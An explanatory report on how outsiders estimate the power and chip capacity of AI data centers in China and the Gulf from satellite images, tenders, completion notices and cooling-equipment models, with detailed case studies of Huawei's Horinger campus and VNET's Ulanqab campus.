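# Mapping AI data centers in China and the Gulf without permits or grid filings

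## What outsiders can measure when permits and grid filings are closed

An AI data center is a building, or a cluster of neighboring buildings, full of chips for training and running AI models. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of these sites, counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The largest need as much electricity as a big city. In July 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had roughly 770,000 chips and a power demand of nearly one gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts), according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026). San Diego averages about 800 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI.

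Data center owners rarely publish figures that outsiders can check, so outsiders have to estimate. In the United States, they can start from public air permits, building permits and requests to connect to the grid. In China and the Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, such records are mostly missing or closed to outsiders. Estimates there rely on satellite images and whatever companies and officials publish, by choice or because they must. Coverage is incomplete everywhere. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Epoch's database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are American.

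The usual measure of a site's size is its IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Total facility power includes those overheads and is always larger. Announcements often give a single figure in megawatts without specifying which it is.

### What American records reveal

American data centers normally need an air permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. In December 2023, Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality allowed Amazon to install 92 generators of 2,500 kilowatts each and four of 750 kilowatts at four street addresses in Loudoun County (Virginia DEQ, 2023). Together they provide 233 MW of permanent backup power. Operators often size their backup to carry the whole site at its peak, so 233 MW is a reasonable first estimate of what the site could draw. Amazon applied in July 2023, and the permit covers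 equipment still "to be constructed", so the planned capacity was on record before the generators were built.

Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites, so a guess based on it can be wrong. Still, the permit records are plentiful. Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* lists permits by site name, county and date, often with Amazon's or Microsoft's own codes for the buildings. Gas turbines need air permits too, so the records also show which sites generate their own main supply. For example, Virginia DEQ (2026) describes an application by the developer Vantage for eight turbines alongside 40 emergency generators at one address in Sterling. Building permits and the documents filed with permit applications add blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned, including those not yet started.

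An interconnection queue is a grid operator's list of requests to connect, and it is mainly useful for showing how much power someone has requested, where, and for when. MISO's *Expedited Project Review Results and Recommendation* (2025), from the operator of the grid in much of the central United States, lists a 1,000 MW load at Pontoon Beach, Illinois, with the substation that would serve it and an expected start in December 2028, but does not name the customer. Plans for a power plant sometimes reveal the size of the data center that requires it. S&P Global found that a 1.64 GW gas plant in Louisiana was proposed in response to a need for more than 2 GW from a data center that Meta was planning.

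Requests for grid connections are easy to make, though. To join the queue in Texas, a company only had to fill out an information form, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. In *ERCOT Update* (2026), Pablo Vegas, the head of the Texas grid operator ERCOT, put the large loads waiting to connect in June 2026 at about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it data centers. By contrast, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counted 9,042 MW with approval to switch on and an observed monthly peak of 3,883 MW. Even in the United States, outsiders often have little information about who is in a queue, where the project is, or how large it is, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Load Growth in Context*.

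Permits have a different weakness: they record what an authority allowed, which may not match what a company installs or emits. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At Colossus 2, the satellite study of nitrogen oxides found emissions from the dedicated gas plant far above what its permit implied. That study used NASA's TEMPO instrument, which observes North America and so cannot check a plant in Inner Mongolia or Abu Dhabi. Public access to US permit information may also narrow. A rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency would remove the federal requirement that states give notice and hold hearings before issuing "minor source" permits, which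 data centers often rely on, S&P Global reported.

Even in the United States, permits and grid filings do not provide certainty. Lacking them mainly makes it harder to predict a site's future, as Epoch AI acknowledges, especially where construction has not begun. Researchers also lose a way to check their models. For a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI estimated the cooling capacity from an image and then found nearly the same capacity in a permit. Analysts can seldom check their estimates this way for a Chinese campus.

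### The substitutes

Other documents can partly replace permits and grid filings. In China, these are mostly by-products of local administration and state purchasing. For the Gulf, they come from companies, state media and, because the most sought-after chips are American, the US government.

| Source | Who publishes it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | |
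| Tender and award notices | Buyers, often state-owned firms or public bodies | Equipment wanted, price, winning bidder | Whether the equipment arrived |
| Project registrations | Local planning authorities | Investor, place, intended scale | Whether construction followed |
| Energy reviews | Provincial and local planning authorities | Expected yearly electricity use | Actual use |
| Completion notices | Local governments | That a particular building is finished | What is inside it |
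| Filings of foreign-listed operators | The companies, under stock exchange and securities rules | Capacity in service and how much of it customers use | Often the customer, usually the chips |
| Computing statistics | Ministries, provinces, official conferences | National or regional totals | Individual sites |
| **The Gulf** | | | |
| Announcements | Developers, their partners, state news agencies | Planned size, partners, promised dates | Progress on the ground |
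| Export approvals | The US Commerce Department, or the companies concerned | Permission to buy American chips, sometimes with a limit | Whether the chips shipped, and to which building |
| Contractor and utility notices | Builders, equipment suppliers, power companies | Scope of work, substations, connection dates | Computing equipment |

An energy review gives a site's expected energy use over a year, which an analyst can convert to average power by dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year. For example, 876 million kilowatt-hours a year (an invented figure) would give an average of 100 MW. That average includes cooling, so IT power would be lower. The peak power the site must be able to supply would be higher than the average.

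A completion notice is narrower but firmer evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, dates the end of one building's construction from a local government notice that the building had completed its "completion acceptance filing." The entry then adds three months to install servers, which is a judgment rather than a documented date.

Official totals of computing power mean little unless the number format is known. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a total of 788 EFLOPS by June 2025, announced at an industry conference that year. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, but chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The 788 EFLOPS figure is for FP16, or 16-bit numbers. An Nvidia H100 is rated twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so comparing totals in different formats can make a country's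 computing power look twice or half as large as it is.

In Memphis, where utility notices are available, they help analysts estimate power capacity from satellite images. The local utility marked two substations for xAI's first site on a satellite image and labeled them 8 MW and 150 MW. An analyst who later saw a third substation, about as big as the second, could infer about another 150 MW, and the utility later confirmed this in an announcement. Without the earlier labels, the analyst would not have known the third substation's capacity.

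### Announced, built and operating capacity

Much of the confusion about foreign sites comes from treating announced, built and operating capacity as one figure. Announced capacity is what somebody has promised, built capacity is what has been constructed, and operating capacity is what is running with chips installed. Of the substitutes above, a press release or project registration concerns announced capacity, and a completion notice concerns built capacity. Very few documents from either region establish operating capacity.

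Even at a site watched as closely as the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Abilene, Texas, an analyst could defend reporting two, four or more buildings on the same day, depending on how complete a building must be to count. Epoch AI's *Records* describes the campus as of March 24, 2026. Two buildings were operating, with 206 MW of IT power. Two more looked complete, but Epoch AI judged that they were still starting up because fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first pair, even though one of them was due by then according to a regulatory filing. A sixth building still lacked its cooling equipment.

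The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, is projected to reach about 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, though construction has already paused once. Readers can at least compare such projections with permits for American sites. For a campus in Abu Dhabi or Xinjiang, there are often no independent documents to support the announced figure, so outsiders have to rely on images of the site.

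### What satellite images show

Free images come mainly from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at a resolution of 10 m, so each pixel covers a 10 m by 10 m square of ground. Google Earth offers sharper images for free, but they are archive images whose date the user cannot choose. Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor sell newer or sharper ones. The Federation of American Scientists puts prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a single recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. Customers can also pay to have a satellite photograph a chosen spot.

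In images with 10 m resolution, an analyst can see land being cleared, the outline of a large building and its roof being closed, which is enough to test a claim that work has begun. At about 50 cm, the analyst can tell apart halls, generators, cooling towers and electrical yards. Counting the fans on top of a cooling unit requires 30 cm or better, because a fan one meter across spans a little over three pixels at 30 cm but only two at 50 cm, where it tends to blur.

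Epoch AI looks for three marks which, taken together, set an AI data center apart from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling units** around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top.
- **Backup generators**, plain rectangular units in a row along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- **A substation**, where high-voltage power from the grid comes down to a voltage the site can use.

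The third mark, the substation, is harder to recognize in China and the UAE than in the United States, where it is an open gray lot full of visible equipment. Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings, with only the outgoing cables visible. The Federation of American Scientists found indoor substations in the UAE too, perhaps to protect the equipment from heat. An analyst trained on Texas sites could miss one. Even after finding it, the analyst cannot count or measure the transformers through the roof, and so cannot use them to check the cooling estimate.

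Sources disagree on whether outsiders can distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones by their visible features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellites are unlikely to be able to do this, and describes cooling mainly as a way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Epoch AI is more hopeful because AI chips produce so much heat in each hall that some cooling equipment has to sit outside. These views can both be right, since dense cooling makes AI work likely but a satellite image can't show which chips are inside. A lack of obvious outdoor fans doesn't rule out AI work either, as Amazon's standard buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips without them.

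Small sites are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling equipment large enough to look out of place. At a tenth of that size, the heat and equipment are harder to spot. The four data centers that one automated image classifier missed were all under 10 MW. Scanning a whole country for large sites is also impractical. Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, only after a newspaper had named the area, and searches for Chinese sites also tend to start from a text, such as a tender, a report of a ceremony, or a company's publicity about a new campus.

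Signs of operation are fainter than signs of construction. Parked cars help a little. Infrared images could help more, because a working data center stays within a narrow range of temperatures all day. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 m.

### From cooling units to computing power

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the equipment that carries the heat away gives a measure of the electricity. This is the idea behind the cooling model, Epoch AI's method of estimating IT power from the type, number and size of the cooling units in an image. The model draws on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to predict how much heat one unit can remove, given such features as the number of its fans and their diameter. Then:

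IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division is there because power supplies and lighting also give off heat, and the cooling must deal with that as well. Total power follows from the first result:

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total power divided by its IT power. Operators normally report it as an annual average. Peak PUE uses maximum capacities instead and tends to be somewhat higher, since cooling uses the most power on hot days. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Even 1.4 might be low for an air-cooled site in the Gulf summer.

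The next step turns power into chips:

Chip count = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip alone. Server overhead allows for the processors, memory and networking that share its server, and IT overhead (1.14 in Epoch AI's model) for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Finally, to compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts each site's computing speed into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak 8-bit speed:

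H100e = total 8-bit speed ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The divisor is the speed of one H100 in operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists double that speed, which assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the numbers in a calculation. Epoch AI leaves out this doubling because, to its knowledge, most of the largest training runs do not use sparsity.

Suppose a hypothetical site has 100 cooling units, each able to remove 1.2 MW of heat, and a cooling overhead of 1.2. Its IT power is 100 × 1.2 ÷ 1.2, or 100 MW, and with a peak PUE of 1.4 its total power is 140 MW. If each chip draws 1 kW, with a server overhead of 1.6 and an IT overhead of 1.25 (values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple), it accounts for 2 kW of IT power, so the site can power 50,000 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 25,300 H100e.

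If each cooling unit removes only 0.9 MW of heat, every figure calculated from that capacity falls by a quarter. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the chips are twice as fast for the same power, the site's computing capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e) doubles, but the image looks the same. The cooling units also look the same if half the racks are empty, so the method can only measure how much computing a site could support.

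The choice of chip therefore needs the most scrutiny in China. Where no company discloses the type, Epoch AI infers it from the owner and the date, assuming that chips go into service about a quarter after their sale. This works fairly well for an American cloud company with well-known suppliers, but is less reliable where the owner may have stockpiled foreign chips or mixed them with domestic ones. The calculation can also be reversed to estimate power needs from a known number of chips, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which covers an earlier database of chip clusters, reports that the rated power of some Chinese chips could not be found.

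Outsiders cannot calculate who uses a data center. A cloud company may own the chips and rent them to an AI developer under a contract that neither publishes. Epoch AI's database lists a chip owner for 86 of its 96 sites and a user for 71, and labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative".

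## Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a data center campus in the Horinger New Area, a development district south of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Once complete, it will be Huawei's biggest computing hub in North China, according to China Daily's *Huawei Cloud data center starts up in Hohhot*. In Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were operating there, with the combined peak speed of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That would make it one of the largest AI data centers in China. They searched the country's main hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, Huawei's campus in Wuhu and VNET's in Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts the Ulanqab campus at the equivalent of 123,000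 H100s.

Cottier and Bye made the estimate without a permit or a chip count from Huawei. They started from the cooling equipment on the roofs and worked out which buildings were running. They then reduced the power figure to allow for empty racks and assumed the remaining racks held the chips Huawei was selling at the time. An error at any of these steps carries through to the final number.

### Three zones and 286 MW

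The campus has West, South and North zones. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing in all three to October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony. Satellite images show that villages disappeared to make way for data centers. The new buildings are nearly identical three-story blocks, so an analyst cannot tell from their outlines which ones hold AI chips.

Their roofs are more informative. In an image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers, which cool water by evaporating some of it, and several small air-cooled chillers. Cottier and Bye could see no cooling equipment on its neighbor. Two buildings in the South zone had many more towers and chillers. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye judged that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left it out.

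The North buildings might instead be AI halls still waiting for their cooling. Their equipment had not changed for at least six months, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. In the South zone, Building 4 was structurally complete except for several cooling towers in February 2025, and Epoch AI first noted the added towers in March 2026. A low-density hall can also hold some AI servers. Leaving out the North zone is reasonable for August 2026, but if the zone does contain AI servers, the estimate is too low.

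Buildings 1 and 2 in the West zone and Buildings 4 and 5 in the South zone appeared complete and had dense cooling. Building 3 had not been started, and Building 6 was under construction. The cooling model gives the four complete buildings a combined built capacity of 286 MW of IT power. Huawei's documentation supports treating them as AI buildings, since it indicates that the campus has "hypernode" servers, designed mainly for training and running large models. The campus probably serves various users and applications, which the estimate does not identify.

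### Fans, vapor and parked cars

To count a building as running, Cottier and Bye first required it to look finished, with its cooling, backup generators and parking lots in place and no construction going on. They then looked for signs of activity.

The most useful sign is the colored "ghosts" that spinning fans leave in satellite images. Many satellite cameras record the different colors of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan blade appears in a different position in each color, while stationary objects line up. Epoch AI found these ghosts on Building 1 in June 2025, on Building 4 in May 2026 and on Building 5 in August 2026.

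Water vapor is another sign of operation, because cooling towers give off moist air that can condense into a visible plume. On March 5, 2026, Building 1 appeared to have vapor above some of its towers, while Building 4 had none and a crane still stood over it. Plumes form more easily in cold air, so a missing plume is stronger evidence in March than in July, especially when another building on the same campus has one. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet operating at full capacity. By May 12, Building 4's fans were turning and there were cars between the main building and the generator enclosure, and Epoch AI counted it as operational. The cars are weak evidence, because they could belong to workers installing servers.

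None of these signs shows how much computing is going on. Fans run during tests and when only some of a building's servers are switched on. Each start date is the date of the first image with a sign of operation, so the actual start may have been earlier. Building 1 could have started at any time between the images of February 24 and June 11, 2025. Epoch AI lists only seven high-resolution images for the whole campus.

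### The completion notice for Building 2

Building 2 showed no signs of operation. It was structurally complete on June 7, 2026, with construction equipment still around it, and by August 18 there was little construction activity. Its date depends on the local government notice mentioned earlier, which dates the building's completion filing to around September 23 and describes the filing as "a critical step toward the project's entry into operation."

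The notice is evidence that the building was finished but not yet running. The second point is useful because Epoch AI's entry has no images from the autumn, and its latest is from August 20. Epoch AI adds three months for installing servers, which puts the expected opening at December 22, 2026.

The other buildings offer a rough test of the three-month allowance. Building 1 was structurally complete on February 24, 2025, and running by June 11, three and a half months later. Building 5 was almost complete on May 12, 2026, and running by August 18. Building 4 took far longer: its paving and landscaping were mostly done in June 2025, but Epoch AI did not count it as operational until May 2026. It had been missing cooling towers, a problem Building 2 does not appear to have. An earlier date for Building 2 is also plausible, because it looked structurally complete more than three months before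 the notice, and installers may not have waited for the paperwork. The notice is good evidence only that the building was finished by late September.

### From 286 MW to 170 MW

Cottier and Bye give 286 MW for the four buildings, but Epoch AI's entry for the campus has only 170 MW operating in the autumn of 2026 and 216 MW once Building 2 opens. Most of the difference is an adjustment for empty racks. In its note on Building 6, Epoch AI explains that, "as with the other buildings", it multiplies capacity by the reported rack occupancy of the Horinger New Area, about 76%. The arithmetic agrees:

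286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

The remaining 1 MW is due to rounding. Subtracting each total in Epoch AI's timeline from the next gives each building's share, and dividing that share by the occupancy rate gives the building's capacity before the adjustment.

| Building | Zone | Operational by | Capacity before adjustment | IT power after adjustment | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 11, 2025 | 56 MW | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
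| 4 | South | May 12, 2026 | 60 MW | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 | South | August 18, 2026 | 110 MW | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | West | December 22, 2026 (estimate) | 61 MW | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |

Building 5 has nearly twice the capacity of any other building, although the shells are nearly identical and the occupancy rate is the same for all. The difference must come from the cooling equipment. Building 5 also accounts for about half of the computing power in operation, so a mistake about its roof would affect the estimate more than a mistake about any other.

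The occupancy rate is weak evidence of how full Huawei's server halls are, because it covers a whole district. By mid-2026 the Horinger New Area had 62 computing centers, according to Inner Mongolia News' *算力规模全国第一后* (2026). They belong to Huawei, the three state telecom carriers, several banks, ByteDance, the video company Kuaishou and others.

The true rate could be higher or lower. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes an industry with both high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity, because developers built much of its capacity before AI companies became the main source of demand. If the empty racks are mostly in older, ordinary halls, Huawei's AI buildings may be more than 76% full. But new buildings take time to fill, and Building 5 had only recently started operating. Rack occupancy is also an imperfect measure of power use, since a rack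 counts as occupied even if its servers draw much less power than it was designed for.

The occupancy adjustment also makes Horinger harder to compare with other sites. The general formulas in Epoch AI's methodology have no occupancy term, so IT power taken straight from the cooling model reflects total capacity, while Horinger's 170 MW covers only the racks in use. The total-capacity figure for Horinger's three running buildings is about 225 MW.

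### From power to chips

Huawei presumably fills its own data center with its own chips. To estimate which ones, Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales over time and assumed that chips go into use four months after their sale, slightly longer than the one quarter Epoch AI assumes elsewhere. On that basis, Building 1 has mostly Ascend 910C chips and some older 910Bs, and the other buildings have only 910Cs. The three running buildings hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

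Dividing 170 MW by 113,000 chips gives about 1.5 kW per chip, including server and IT overhead. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI's general method combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74. That factor comes from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips in one rack. Huawei links larger groups of weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips across 16 racks, according to Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's chip plans. If the extra networking raised the true factor to 2.0, the same power would support 13% fewer chips.

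Cottier and Bye rate the 910C at around 0.76 H100e based on Huawei's disclosures, so 105,000 of them come to just under 80,000 H100e. The 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000. Building 1 provides about 450 H100e per megawatt and the two newer buildings about 485, which is consistent with only Building 1 having older chips.

The choice of chip for the newer buildings is uncertain. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950PR, from Huawei's next generation, was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. With a four-month lag, some could have reached Building 5 by August. The Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which makes it slower than the 910C by this measure. If Building 5 used Ascend 950s at the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI assumes for them in Building 6, it would provide about 23,000 H100e instead of 40,000.

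The 910C still seems the better assumption, because Huawei designed the 950PR for one stage of running AI models, processing the user's input, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make roughly 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026. The assumption is less certain for Building 2. In early October 2026, Zheng (2026) reported in *内蒙古自贸试验区呼和浩特片区实现多领域突破* that China Telecom was testing the systems of a cluster meant for 10,000 or more Ascend 950DTs, the other chip of the new generation, at its own site in Hohhot. Huawei was presumably equipping Building 2 at about the same time.

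### What makes the interval so wide

Cottier and Bye's 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, an almost fourfold range. Changing one assumption at a time shows roughly how much each one affects the estimate.

| Assumption | Epoch AI's choice | Alternative | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | Model's estimate | 1.4 times lower or higher | 58,000 or 113,000 H100e |
| Rack occupancy | About 76% | 50% or 100% | 53,000 or 107,000 H100e |
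| Chips in Building 5 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 | 64,000 H100e |
| Lag from sale to use | Four months | Short enough that Building 1 has only 910Cs | 82,000 H100e |

Cooling capacity and occupancy matter most. The lag has little effect on Building 1 but matters more for later buildings, because it affects whether they could contain Ascend 950s.

No single change in the table moves the total to either end of the interval, but two changes together can. The total falls to about 38,000 H100e if the cooling model overestimates by a factor of 1.4 and only half the racks are in use, and it rises to about 142,000 if the model underestimates by the same factor and 95% of the racks are in use. These combinations are illustrative and are not Epoch AI's own calculation, but they suggest that the interval is about the right width.

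### How the cooling model has performed

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be as much as double or as little as half the model's estimate, depending on operating conditions. But Epoch AI's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true capacity. One was the Google building in Omaha mentioned earlier, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gave 210.5 MW, and the water flow stated in the permit converts to about 212 MW.

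In other cases, Epoch AI could compare the model's predictions only with a second estimate, such as one based on the number of chips. Those predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. This range somewhat understates the model's error, because the largest error was originally bigger and Epoch AI then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. The 80% range given earlier, a factor of 1.4 either way, is more cautious. For the four buildings at Horinger, it gives roughly 200 to 400 MW before the occupancy adjustment.

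The worst known mistake came from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, but the units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that turned 40 MW into 60 MW would be much easier to miss.

The roofs at Horinger have both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which the model treats differently. An analyst therefore has to identify each unit correctly and understand how the two types work together. If the chillers are backups for when the towers cannot run, adding both capacities would overstate the IT power.

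### Whether the model works in China

The tests that Epoch AI describes in most detail are of American sites. A cooling tower of a given design removes as much heat in Inner Mongolia as in Nebraska if the air and water are the same, but engineers may choose and combine the equipment differently.

Hohhot has an average temperature of 7.7 °C, and data centers there can use natural cooling for about six months of the year, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *草原上崛起算力之城* (2026). This saves electricity but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of cooling units, because a data center that runs all year needs enough cooling for the hottest days of summer.

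The Hohhot data center of China Mobile, a state telecom carrier, now uses waste heat from a power plant to produce cooling, and sends it through the pipes of the district heating network. Zheng reports that this lowered the PUE of one building from 1.315 to 1.209. The model would underestimate such a building because cooling that arrives through a pipe does not show up on the roof. Zheng describes the project as the first of its kind in China, so Huawei's older buildings are unlikely to do the same.

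The best local comparison is China Mobile's AI computing center in the Horinger New Area, where two new buildings have a total IT power of 120 MW, or 60 MW each on average, according to Yicai's *全球运营商最大单体智算中心扩容项目竣工* (2026). Before the occupancy adjustment, Epoch AI's figures imply 56 to 61 MW for three of Huawei's four buildings. The match may be partly luck, since the buildings have different owners and designs, but it shows that about 60 MW is a realistic size for an AI building in this district. It doesn't support the 110 MW figure for Building 5.

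The same project casts doubt on the cost estimate. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the operating part of the campus at $6.4 billion. It applies the same costs per watt to every site it tracks, including $12 million per megawatt for construction and land. China Mobile's contract was worth 2.7 billion yuan for 120 MW, or a little over $3 million per megawatt at about seven yuan to the dollar. The contract may exclude land and some of the equipment, but those exclusions alone probably don't explain a fourfold gap. Everlyn and colleagues likewise find that Chinese developers build at unit costs that Western developers cannot match.

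### Checks against Huawei's sales and Hohhot's total

Cottier and Bye checked their result against Huawei's chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 Ascend 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Assuming a four-month lag between sale and use, those are the chips that could have been in use by August. Horinger's share of the 910Cs would be about 11%, which is plausible for one of the chipmaker's largest data centers.

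The check can rule out a gross overestimate but cannot distinguish between 60,000 and 120,000 H100e. Even the top of the interval, 141,000 H100e, would require only about 186,000 Ascend 910Cs, or a fifth of the total. The check is also not fully independent, because Cottier and Bye used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings.

Hohhot's official total sets another rough limit on the campus's computing power. In December 2026, People's Daily's *呼和浩特深耕绿色算力新赛道* (2026) put the computing power in service in all of Hohhot, which includes Horinger, at 211,000 PFLOPS, or 211 EFLOPS, without giving a number format. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus has 160 EFLOPS in 8-bit numbers. If Ascend chips, like the H100, are half as fast with 16-bit numbers, that is 80 EFLOPS. This would be 38% of the city's total if the official figure is also in 16-bit numbers, as the national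 total cited earlier was. If the official figure were in 8-bit numbers, Huawei alone would account for about three quarters of the city's computing power, and the top of Epoch AI's interval would exceed the city's total.

### Colossus 2 and the projection to 2028

Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's campus. Counting only the uncertainty about Horinger, the ratio ranges from 8 to 31. Their claim that the campus has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity is therefore likely but not certain. Without the occupancy adjustment, the ratio would be about 11.

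The gap in electricity is much smaller. Colossus 2 uses nearly 1 GW, while the operating buildings at Horinger have 170 MW of IT power, or about 240 MW in total with a peak PUE of 1.4. Colossus 2 therefore uses between four and six times as much power, depending on whether its figure includes cooling. Better chips account for most of the remaining difference in computing power, since Nvidia's B200 and B300 are each worth about 2.5 H100e and the Ascend 910C only 0.76.

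Epoch AI projects 351 MW and 141,000 H100e at Horinger in early 2028. The increase comes from Building 2 and then Building 6, with Building 6 expected to add 135 MW and 37,000 H100e. Building 6 has no finished roof equipment to count, so Epoch AI starts from a report that it can hold 100,000 AI chips of the Ascend 950 generation. Epoch AI assumes that these will be 950DTs and applies the same 76% occupancy. The estimate for Building 6 is therefore based on announced capacity, which is weaker evidence than the cooling estimates for the other four buildings.

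If the projection is right, IT power at the campus will roughly double, but computing power will rise by only about three quarters because the Ascend 950 has a lower 8-bit speed than the 910C. Epoch AI says Huawei gave the new chip smaller computing dies than the 910C's, probably because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can make small dies with fewer defects. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan.

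Epoch AI expects Building 6 to open on February 17, 2028. To get this date, it averaged the roughly two years that earlier buildings at Horinger took from the start of the shell to nearly full operation and the estimated 550 days for a similar building in Wuhu. The building may well open sooner. In October 2026 Zheng reported that the third building in Huawei's South zone had recently topped out, meaning its structure had reached full height. That building is almost certainly Building 6, the only new one under construction in August. Everlyn and colleagues find that Chinese developers routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in under 12 months.

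The design is new for Huawei in northern China, however, so earlier buildings are a less reliable guide. Cooling, computing equipment and power supply will be on separate levels, and Huawei plans to link the chips in groups of 1,024. The projection leaves out Building 3, where construction had not begun by August 2026, and a possible second phase that, according to one unconfirmed report, could bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings.

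## VNET in Ulanqab and Alibaba in Zhangbei: known buildings, uncertain chips and users

Huawei owns the Horinger campus and makes AI chips, so analysts can reasonably guess what is inside. They know less about two other large campuses in northern China. VNET, a Nasdaq-listed company that rents out data center space, is building one in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Alibaba, the internet and cloud company, has the other in Zhangbei County, Hebei, northwest of Beijing. Satellite images show the buildings and cooling equipment clearly enough to estimate power. Estimates of computing capacity also depend on which chips the owners bought, and outsiders are not sure who owns the chips in Ulanqab.

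### VNET's buildings and the three-month rule

Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing in Ulanqab to late March 2024, when VNET announced its signing ceremony with the city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings. By February 5, 2025, five buildings were under construction, all with chillers in place but none with a complete roof. Cooling equipment at this campus therefore indicates how large a building will be, not that it is nearly ready.

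As with Building 2 at Horinger, Epoch AI dates each opening three months after the structure looks complete.

| Building | Structure complete | Counted as operating from | IT power added | Computing power added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2025 | July 1, 2025 | 38 MW | 21,000 H100e |
| 2 and 5 | August 2025 | November 1, 2025 | 133 MW | 74,000 H100e |
| 4 | September 2025 | December 1, 2025 | 50 MW | 28,000 H100e |
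| Total | | | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e |

The opening dates are assumptions. Epoch AI describes the same four buildings as operational in a March 2026 image, but it mentions no spinning fans or water vapor like those at Horinger. The 221 MW figure is good evidence of built capacity but weaker evidence of operating capacity.

By August 2025, work had started on the final roofs of Buildings 3 and 4, and Building 4 was complete a month later. Epoch AI has never counted Building 3 as operating and gives no reason. If it opened soon after Building 4, the estimate is too low by perhaps 55 MW, the average for the other four buildings.

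Epoch AI projects 700 MW and 388,000 H100e once nine buildings are running. It dates this to September 1, 2027, but notes that it could be late 2027 or early 2028. The western group, Buildings 6 to 9, is on track to take about two years from land clearing to operation, twice as long as the eastern group. Building 9 is ahead of the rest. It had all its chillers in May 2026 and could open by the end of that year. Epoch AI's latest image is from May, so its current total would not include Building 9 if it has opened since.

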